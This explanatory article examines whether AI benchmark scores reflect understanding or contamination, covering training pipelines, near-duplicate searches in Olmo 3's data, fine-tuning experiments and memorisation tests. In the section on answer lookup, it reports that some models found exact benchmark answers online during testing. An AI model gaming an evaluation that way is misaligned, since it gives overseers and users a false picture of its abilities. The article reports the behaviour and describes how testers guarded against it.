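# Do math and coding benchmark scores show that AI models understand, or that they trained on similar problems?

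## What a high score can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare their models. Many benchmarks test mathematics or programming because a computer can check most of the answers. Since late 2024, language models have scored as well as or better than strong human contestants on such tests. People have disagreed from the start about whether these scores show understanding or only training on similar problems.

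### The scores that started the dispute

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Its best-known result was on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong American high-school students. The exam has two versions a year, each with 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 problems, compared with 9.3% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. On Codeforces, a website that runs live programming contests and rates entrants, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th.

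In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. By DeepSeek's own figures, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1 matched a newer version of o1 on AIME, Codeforces and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 (29 of 30 problems), according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

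| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH or MATH-500 | Codeforces rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 60.3% | 808 | OpenAI |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 1673 | OpenAI |
| o1, December 2024 | 79.2% | 96.4% | 2061 | OpenAI's figures, as DeepSeek gives them |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 2029 | DeepSeek |
| o3 as announced, December 2024 | 96.7% | not given | 2727 | Neowin |

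The rows come from more than one experiment. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied OpenAI's published numbers. It calculated R1's Codeforces rating from ten second-division contests, while OpenAI had used first-division contests for o1's rating of 1673. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and the AIME figures for o1 and R1 are pass@1 scores. When OpenAI let o1 answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function to choose among them, it rose to 93%.

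These scores are now old, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. When it was announced, o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 2% for earlier models. AIME scores soon had little room left to improve. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its smaller model o4-mini scored 99.5% on that year's problems when it could run Python code, and warned against comparing this with scores earned without tools.

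On the day OpenAI announced o3, some observers asked whether the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*. They were reacting to o3's score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of small visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. The benchmark's creator, François Chollet, answered that OpenAI had not built AGI, though he called the result a big milestone. Earlier language models, he argued in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), "memorize, fetch, apply". They store millions of small procedures from human text and run whichever one matches the prompt. Such a system can reach any level of skill on tasks that its training data covers and still fail on a new one. Chollet thought o3 had overcome this limit by recombining procedures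 while it worked on a problem.

ARC Prize reported in the same post that OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the score of 75.7% on 100 private puzzles. OpenAI never released that system to the public. ARC Prize later explained that the o3 released in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC-AGI and could not use as much computation per question.

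### Four kinds of test

Graders for AIME and MATH-500 check only the final answer against a key. A blind guess on an AIME problem is right about once in a thousand tries, so guessing explains very little of a high AIME score. But on either test, a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer earns full credit.

Proof contests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, require a complete written argument for each problem, which human graders score out of seven points. This is slower than checking a final answer and depends on the graders' judgement, which also makes proofs hard to train on. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness was too difficult to determine, so R1 was trained far more to produce answers than to justify them.

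In competitive programming, the model reads a problem and writes a program that must give the right output on hidden inputs within time and memory limits. Venues include Codeforces and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI gives contestants ten hours for six problems, with up to 50 submissions on each and partial credit for subtasks. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 scored 395.64 out of 600 points on the 2024 IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

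Software repair is closer to paid work. The standard benchmark has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model receives a bug report and the project's code, and edits the files. The edited code must then pass tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before human programmers fixed the bug, while the rest already passed and are there to check that the edit broke nothing else. At its announcement, o3 solved 71.7% of the tasks, 22.8 percentage points more than o1.

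### Where test material can enter training

Developers train a reasoning model in stages, and a test problem can enter the training data at any stage. R1 is a good example because DeepSeek published so much about its data.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, the base model under R1, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. Such data can include contest problems and the solutions, translations and discussion that circulate with them online. DeepSeek-V3's data extends to July 2024, several months after AIME 2024 took place. DeepSeek therefore deleted every text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its reference solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It conceded that this filter cannot catch a paraphrase. It also noticed that some web pages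 held many answers written by OpenAI's models, so one company's model can pick up material from another's published output.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples. R1's set held about 800,000 examples, including roughly 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in code. DeepSeek made most of the reasoning examples by having an earlier version of the model attempt problems and keeping the correct attempts. If a test problem gets into that set of problems, the model trains on a complete worked solution to it, in its own style, even if nobody ever published one.

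The stage that distinguishes reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company describes the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update then depends on how the attempt compares with the rest of its group:

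Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore works on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. RLVR needs only a question and a final answer, so an answer key is enough to contaminate this stage.

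DeepSeek first applied RLVR to the base model without fine-tuning it beforehand, and called the result R1-Zero. During training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That score is hard to interpret, partly because DeepSeek's practice problems resembled benchmark problems. For R1, they included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, much like those in AIME; 17,000 programming problems like those on Codeforces; and 8,000 bug repairs from GitHub with tests attached, much like those in SWE-bench. DeepSeek says it took the mathematics problems only from competitions before 2023, which would exclude AIME 2024.

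### Five explanations

A high score may reflect general competence, meaning that the model has methods that work on a wide range of problems, including ones unlike those in its training. Most readers interpret a high score this way.

A high score may reflect contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems or solutions in the training data. These can be exact copies or near-duplicates, which have the same content in different words. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its bug reports and repairs are public. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models pretrained on internet text are likely to be contaminated on the benchmark's tasks.

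A model can also score well through test-specific practice, which means training on problems of the same type and format as the test, but not on the test problems themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school-style word problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need step-by-step reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. This practice breaks no rules, and human contestants prepare in the same way, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the score as evidence about other kinds of work.

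OpenAI measured the effect of such practice on its own model. For the 2024 IOI, it gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and guided it to produce answers in the contest's submission format. The model's Codeforces rating rose from 1673 to 1807. A hand-built procedure for choosing among many candidate programs then raised it to 2214. After more reinforcement learning, o3 later reached 2724 without that procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* treats o3's gain on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that the improvement extends beyond contests. That gain would be transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in training, only if o3's additional training contained few software repair tasks.

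Answer lookup happens during the test, when a model with access to files or the web finds an existing solution. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it acknowledged that the models sometimes found exact answers online when browsing was on, for instance in blog posts that quoted sample problems. OpenAI blocked the sites where it had seen this happen. It also had a second model read every attempt, and counted an attempt as wrong if the tested model had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the answer. It allowed scholarly articles that happened to contain the answer. That distinction is reasonable but not sharp, and another tester could choose a different rule.

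Finally, the test may be faulty. Weak checkers inflate scores by passing wrong answers. Audits of SWE-bench found overly strict checkers, which lower scores by rejecting right answers. Strict checkers can also make a pass misleading. One task in the original SWE-bench required a warning message in exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. A model that passes such a test was probably trained on text containing that wording.

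### Why the explanations mix

All five can be true of the same score. A model can have real mathematical skill, the equivalent of thousands of hours of contest practice, and a few leaked problems in its training data. All three would affect its score, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

For contamination, simple arithmetic sets a limit. Let s be the score, c the share of test problems that leaked, and q the success rate on the rest. Suppose the model gets every leaked problem right. Then

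s = c + (1 − c)q, and so q = (s − c)/(1 − c).

If a model scores 80% and a tenth of the problems leaked, it still solves 78% of the clean ones, assuming it solves every leaked problem. If half leaked, it still solves 60%. For recall alone to explain R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, about 74% of the problems, or 22 of 30, would have to be in the training data and become retrievable only after reinforcement learning. That is possible in principle, but one or two forum posts containing leaked problems would not be enough. This calculation does not measure the effect of practice on similar problems, which can raise the solve rate on clean ones.

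To separate the explanations, researchers change the problems and see what happens to the score.

| Explanation | Same problem, reworded | New problem, same type | Problem of another type | Problem nobody has solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | Score holds | Score holds at equal difficulty | Score falls a little | Model solves some |
| Contamination, exact copy | Score falls | Score falls | No advantage | No advantage |
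| Contamination, near-duplicate | Score may hold | Score falls | No advantage | No advantage |
| Test-specific practice | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls | Few successes, where practised methods suffice |
| Answer lookup | Score holds while a search still finds the answer | Score falls | Depends on what is online | No answer to find |
| Faulty grading | Error persists with the same checker | Error persists with the same checker | Depends on the new checker | Apparent solutions fail a proper check |

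General competence and test-specific practice predict the same results in the first two columns. A high score on this year's AIME shows that the model did not memorise the paper, but the score may still come from heavy practice on AIME-like problems. Only the last two columns help distinguish these explanations. Failure there is hard to interpret, however, because most competent mathematicians have never solved a famous open problem, and a good programmer may write poor proofs.

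The table also suggests a working definition of understanding. A model understands a kind of problem to the extent that it still succeeds after these changes. Under this definition, understanding is a matter of degree, and experiments can measure it. Some people, including Nwadike and colleagues, also want the written steps to be valid and to reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

### How much of a drop is noise

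All these comparisons look for a change in a score, and scores on small tests change by chance. If a model solves a share p of N problems, and the problems are a random draw from all those that could have appeared, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

A score of 80% on one year's 30 AIME problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range, two standard errors either way, is roughly 65% to 95%. R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 on AIME 2024 is therefore too small to show that R1 is better. On a test with 500 problems, the standard error at 80% falls to 1.8 points.

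DeepSeek ran R1 64 times on each AIME problem and averaged the results, which removes most of the luck in any single run but not the luck in which 30 problems the examiners chose. Suppose a model always solves 20 of the problems and solves each of the other ten 40% of the time. Its expected score is 80%, with a standard error of 7.3 points for one attempt per problem and 5.2 points for 64. Further attempts would not reduce the error much more.

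A comparison of scores on two separate exams combines the errors of both. At around 80% on 30 problems each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. A fall from 80% on an old AIME to 70% on a new one is weak evidence of contamination, since a slightly harder exam or chance would produce it. A fall to 40% is more than three standard errors and needs a better explanation. Researchers can reduce the noise by pooling several contests, or by rewording the same problems and comparing results on each problem with results on its reworded version.

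## Searching the training data for test problems

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test problems. Developers can do this before training and delete what they find, and outsiders can do it afterwards if the developer publishes the data. Exact copies are easy to find, but reworded ones take more work, and researchers disagree about how similar a problem must be to a test problem to count as a reworded copy.

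### How a search works

The method that takes the least compute looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program lists every n-gram in a test problem and flags any training text that contains one of them. DeepSeek uses n-grams of 10 words, the Qwen team 13, and Anthropic 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. These details come from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from nine model releases. Only Google, for Gemini 2.5, mentioned searching by meaning as well, and it did not explain how.

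An n-gram search easily misses reworded problems. Problem 297 in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." Flattening turns [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. In the training data of the language model Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found an exercise that begins "Given a nested list of integers, write a function" and describes the same task. The longest run of words the two questions share is "write a function". The solutions also differ, since MBPP's program keeps a stack of lists left to unpack, while the program in the training data calls itself on each inner list. A filter that looks for shared runs of 10 or 13 words misses this pair, and one that looks for runs of three words would catch it but would also delete a large share of all programming exercises.

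N-gram filters also raise false alarms. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give the example of multiple-choice questions that list the same answer options in the same order but ask different things.

The next step is to compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

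cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score suggests that two texts are near-duplicates but doesn't prove it. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were near-duplicates. The share climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8, so any threshold either misses some duplicates or removes some texts that aren't duplicates. *DeepDistill* (2025), which describes a training set of 3.34 million questions for reasoning models, is a rare case of a developer using this method. Its developers removed every question with a similarity above 0.9 to an AIME 2024 problem. This threshold probably leaves many reworded problems in the data, although the developers used a different embedding model from Spiesberger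 and colleagues, so the two scales may not match.

Researchers then have to decide which candidates are duplicates. A person can read a few hundred pairs, but for larger numbers they use a language model to judge the pairs, and they compare a sample of its judgments with human ones.

### What DeepSeek's filter can rule out

DeepSeek took only the first step. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also applied its ten-word filter to the mathematics examples for fine-tuning and the questions for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that R1's results reflect "genuine problem-solving capabilities rather than memorization of test data", but concedes in the next paragraph that the training data may contain paraphrased problems from benchmarks released before 2024.

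The concession weakens the conclusion for MATH-500, whose problems have been public since 2021. It also applies to AIME 2024, even though that exam falls outside the stated dates, because people had several months to post reworded versions of the problems before DeepSeek's July 2024 data cut-off. The company has a stronger case for CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filters of this type on pairs that their own search had confirmed as near-duplicates. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, did best on pairs from CodeForces, a benchmark of problems from the contest site of that name. It caught 6.5% of them, and Anthropic's caught 0.8%. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. They would probably catch a larger share in raw data, because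 these pairs came from a dataset that its developers had already filtered. Even so, the results show that a dataset can pass a standard filter and still contain many near-duplicates.

### Near-duplicates in Olmo 3's data

The Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo 3, publishes its models' training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. For each test problem, they ranked the texts in each of five datasets by cosine similarity to the problem. They then selected 100 candidates from the top 0.1%, either the closest or a random sample. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge each pair of test problem and candidate text, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash had flagged.

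Every MBPP problem had at least one near-duplicate among its closest candidates, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. When the researchers counted only the closest candidate for each problem, the CodeForces share fell to 28.4%. They consider their figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand and found errors in both directions. On CodeForces, it missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, so 75.9% may well be too low. On MBPP, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated pairs. If those errors are independent, a batch of 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰), so finding at least one duplicate for every problem is weak evidence by itself.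 It is stronger evidence that about 40% of the MBPP candidates were near-duplicates, because false alarms could account for only a small part of that share.

A larger difficulty is how to define a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Most of the CodeForces pairs they confirmed were different problems solved by the same algorithm.

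| Relation of training text to test problem | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, copied, reworded or translated | 27.1% | 30.4% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

A test problem and its matching training exercise can be only loosely related. MBPP problem 125 is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching exercise is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the string problem into the list problem, but the solver has to notice this. A student who learned the algorithm from a textbook and then spotted the connection would get credit for understanding it. Under a stricter definition of near-duplicates,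 which requires the same content in different words, only the pairs in the top row of the table clearly qualify, and the others are closer to test-specific practice.

Even when the training data does contain a test problem, the solution given with it may be wrong. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data restates a CodeForces problem about two players who take turns eating cakes, including its numerical limits, but the program that follows is incorrect. For five cakes with tastiness values 1 to 5, it returns 2 instead of 3.

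The search also found exact copies of test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test puzzles, according to the latest version of the study. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), a version from earlier in the year, reported 70%, but that figure holds only for puzzles of four by four and larger. The Olmo team has since fixed the leak.

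The leak seems to have had little effect on the score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. A model that had memorised the leaked puzzles and failed all the others would have scored 49.5%. Researchers therefore cannot determine how much leaked problems raised a score just by finding them in the training data.

### Training on duplicates deliberately

To measure the effect of training on duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of only one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark. The fine-tuning data contains no duplicates of the other half, so a gain there comes from practice on the same type of problem. Any extra gain on the duplicated half comes from exposure to those particular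 problems.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Before | After, seen half | After, unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, near-duplicates, most altered | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
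| ZebraLogic, most altered | 36.9% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.1%, 50.4% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

**MuSR** consists of long stories that require several steps of deduction, such as murder mysteries with two suspects. For the near-duplicates, a language model wrote new stories with the same logic. The model trained on them gained about 20 points on both halves, so nearly all of the gain came from practice rather than from having seen the particular mysteries. Part of the gain may reflect the quality of Claude's worked solutions. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, training on exact copies raised the score to 82.5%, compared with 87.1% in the matching run with Claude.

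None of the texts in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR were duplicates, and fine-tuning on them barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity of topic is not enough. But Olmo's data contains nothing much like a MuSR mystery. A more demanding test would be to fine-tune on newly invented mysteries whose logic matches no test item. The score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, did not change, but Olmo 3 scores only a little above random guessing on it, so a real improvement might not have shown up.

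Training on exact copies of **ZebraLogic** puzzles raised the score by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Near-duplicates hardly helped. When the researchers reordered the clues, replaced the categories (such as colours with shapes) and paraphrased the text of the training puzzles all at once, the score fell by more than 8 points. They suspect that the altered puzzles and solutions were too different from the test. About half of the puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to the model. The related benchmark, ARC-Challenge, tests school science, so its flat score is little evidence about logic puzzles.

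MBPP is an exception to the pattern. Training on exact copies led largely to memorisation, raising the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half. Near-duplicates raised the scores on those halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate set of short Python problems, by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the increase is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP problems is only about one and a half times its standard error.

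One plausible reason for the HumanEval gain is that the near-duplicates were good teaching material. Claude had written several different programs for each exercise, with a comment above each line. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers suggested that this variety forced the model to generalise. The model also improved at short Python tasks outside the benchmark, which is a modest form of transfer.

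### A more realistic dose

All of that fine-tuning data consisted of duplicates, whereas real training data contains only a few. Spiesberger and colleagues used their MBPP result to choose a realistic proportion. If 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test problem are near-duplicates, then 0.4 × 0.001 of all texts, or 4 in 10,000, are near-duplicates of that problem. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with near-duplicates of 125 MuSR stories, four per story.

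After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on the unseen stories, compared with 51.0% for a version trained on clean examples. Near-duplicates also raised the scores of Qwen3-8B by 9.9 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 11.4. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain, because the two versions scored the same after five passes and part of the later gap came from the clean version getting worse. When trained on exact copies, the two Qwen models scored 99–100% on the seen stories but 66% and 75% on the unseen ones.

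Duplicates of each story appeared at the rate measured for MBPP, but MBPP is an extreme case. Its exercises are so basic that similar ones are very common. The search found tens of near-duplicates for a typical MBPP problem and only a few for a typical CodeForces problem. Because all 125 stories received duplicates at once, MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through them ten times. The models also began at 50–55%, close to the score from guessing between two suspects. Adding 10 points is easier from there than for a model that already solves most of the test.

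### Whether this explains recent progress

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that soft contamination, their term for near-duplicates in training data, confounds benchmark scores, and they hypothesise that it accounts for part of the recent rise in those scores. Their experiments support the conclusion for small models, where a higher score can come from practice that the test's designers did not intend to measure. The hypothesis needs more evidence, because the evidence that near-duplicates are common and the evidence that they raise scores come mostly from different benchmarks. The clearest gains were on MuSR, but the researchers found no natural near-duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Near-duplicates of CodeForces problems are common, but the researchers did not fine-tune models on them. MBPP has both kinds of evidence, and the gain from fine-tuning there spread to a related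 benchmark.

A study of one model's data also cannot show a trend. Near-duplicates could explain rising scores only if they became more common from one generation of models to the next, or had a growing effect. This is plausible because training datasets have grown, and many developers now use language models to rewrite their data, which can produce near-duplicates in bulk. Yang and colleagues showed that deliberately training a much smaller model on reworded test problems could raise it to GPT-4's level on three benchmarks, including HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nobody has measured how often reworded test problems end up in a leading model's training data by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking, and call the gains partly shallow rather than illusory.

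They also discuss an objection to the whole approach, which is that a model's narrow skill may not matter if developers can train it on every common type of task. For someone who needs short Python functions, a model that has practised thousands of them is better. The objection is weaker when someone uses the same score to predict performance on unfamiliar work, where the practice may not help.

### How much early exposure fades

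The point in training at which a test problem appears also matters, because later training can erase its effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted exact copies of benchmark questions into the training data 4 to 144 times. A 774-million-parameter model trained on the "Chinchilla" amount of data, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, correctly answered 49% of new questions, 65% of those that appeared four times in its training data and 96% of those that appeared 144 times.

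Longer training shrank the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of each question added 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, and nothing detectable at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. When the copies all came early, about five more Chinchilla amounts of clean data erased the effect of even 144 copies. Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of each question partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, which raised accuracy by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

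*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment alongside many others in a single training run. It confirms that the effect grows with repetition and can fade, though it may not fade completely after the most intensive contamination.

It is unclear how far this applies to a model like R1. Its base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 20 times the Chinchilla amount counting only the parameters used for each token, or 1.1 times counting all of them. Bordt and colleagues tested models that use all their parameters for every token, so their results do not show which count matters. They also found that larger models retained more when trained on the same amount of data. Four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

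Their tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly on common sense and general knowledge, and the contamination was always in pretraining. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come last, so little training follows that could erase what the model learns from them. A model may also forget the text of a problem but keep the method it learned from it. Forgetting is therefore a reason to worry less about old, scattered forum posts as an explanation for high scores, but a much weaker reason to worry less about duplicates in a fine-tuning set.

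### Models whose data nobody outside can search

Outsiders can run such a search only where the developer has published the training data, and no developer of a leading model, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has done so. DeepSeek has released R1 but not its training data, so outside researchers cannot check the company's account of the ten-word filter. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data are at a disadvantage. The researchers could find the ZebraLogic leak only because the Olmo team had published its data, and there is no reason to think that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than its closed competitors.

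Developers could run a better search themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues propose a small public model that checks whether two problems are near-duplicates, and want developers to report how many it finds. Their prototype for CodeForces agreed with the Gemini judge on 95% of pairs and found 84% of the duplicates the judge had flagged. Until developers publish such counts, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in an AI model's behaviour, for example by testing whether it can complete a benchmark problem from its opening words.

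## Testing whether a model remembers the problems

In a completion test, the tester gives a model the opening of a benchmark problem and asks it to continue. Nobody can reliably work out the second half of a contest problem word for word from the first half, so a model that often reproduces it has almost certainly trained on the text. Other tests measure the probability the model assigns to a problem's wording, or check whether it gives the right answer without writing out any steps.

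### Completing a problem from its opening words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete benchmark problems from their opening words. They compared Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) wrote the rest of the question exactly and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

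The researchers then gave each model the first 60% of every problem in six benchmarks and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in math.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, the contest that leads to AIME | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
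| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks are newer than Qwen2.5, and the model couldn't complete any of their problems. But the models also completed almost none of MinervaMath, which has been public since 2022, so we can't reliably tell from a benchmark's age whether a model remembers it.

The result also depends on how much of the problem the model sees. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80% of each, and Llama completed 3, although neither model could have trained on that exam. AIME problems often end in a stock phrase, such as "find m + n", which a model can guess. Guessing the rest is much harder with only 40% of the text, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.6% for Llama. The same approach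 works for code, where some models can reproduce SWE-bench's gold patches, the human-written code changes that serve as reference solutions.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and Llama answered 2.4%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the version of Llama they used answers only 1.6% correctly when given the full problems. Llama's instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to answer questions, is a fairer comparison. In the extended results, it answers 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones correctly. Some of its correct answers to truncated problems may be lucky guesses, and it may remember a few problems too. Still, Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps about three-quarters of its full score when 40% of each problem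 is missing, while the instruction-tuned Llama keeps about a third.

### Measuring how probable the text is

A language model gives a probability to each token, based on the tokens before it. Training on a text raises those probabilities. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, so the Min-K% test uses only the k% of tokens that the model found least probable. If E is the set of those tokens in a text x, then

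Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so E contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If training on the text raises them to 0.2 and 0.3, the score rises to −1.4. A high score suggests that the model has seen the text, but an ordinary sentence can also score high because its words are all easy to predict.

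Researchers often measure how well such a test works by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to a randomly chosen text that the model did not train on, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect test gets 100%.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compares several contamination tests on 13 models whose training data is public, scoring whole datasets instead of single texts. Min-K% had an AUROC of 78.5%, and the paper's own test, CoDeC, reached 99.9%.

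CoDeC measures how the model reacts to examples. The tester computes the average log-probability of a problem's tokens, puts one or more other problems from the same benchmark in front of it, and computes the average again:

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after the examples − average log-probability of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the share of problems for which Δ is negative. Examples from an unfamiliar benchmark usually make the model more confident because they show it the style and format. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the examples teach it little and can disrupt its recall.

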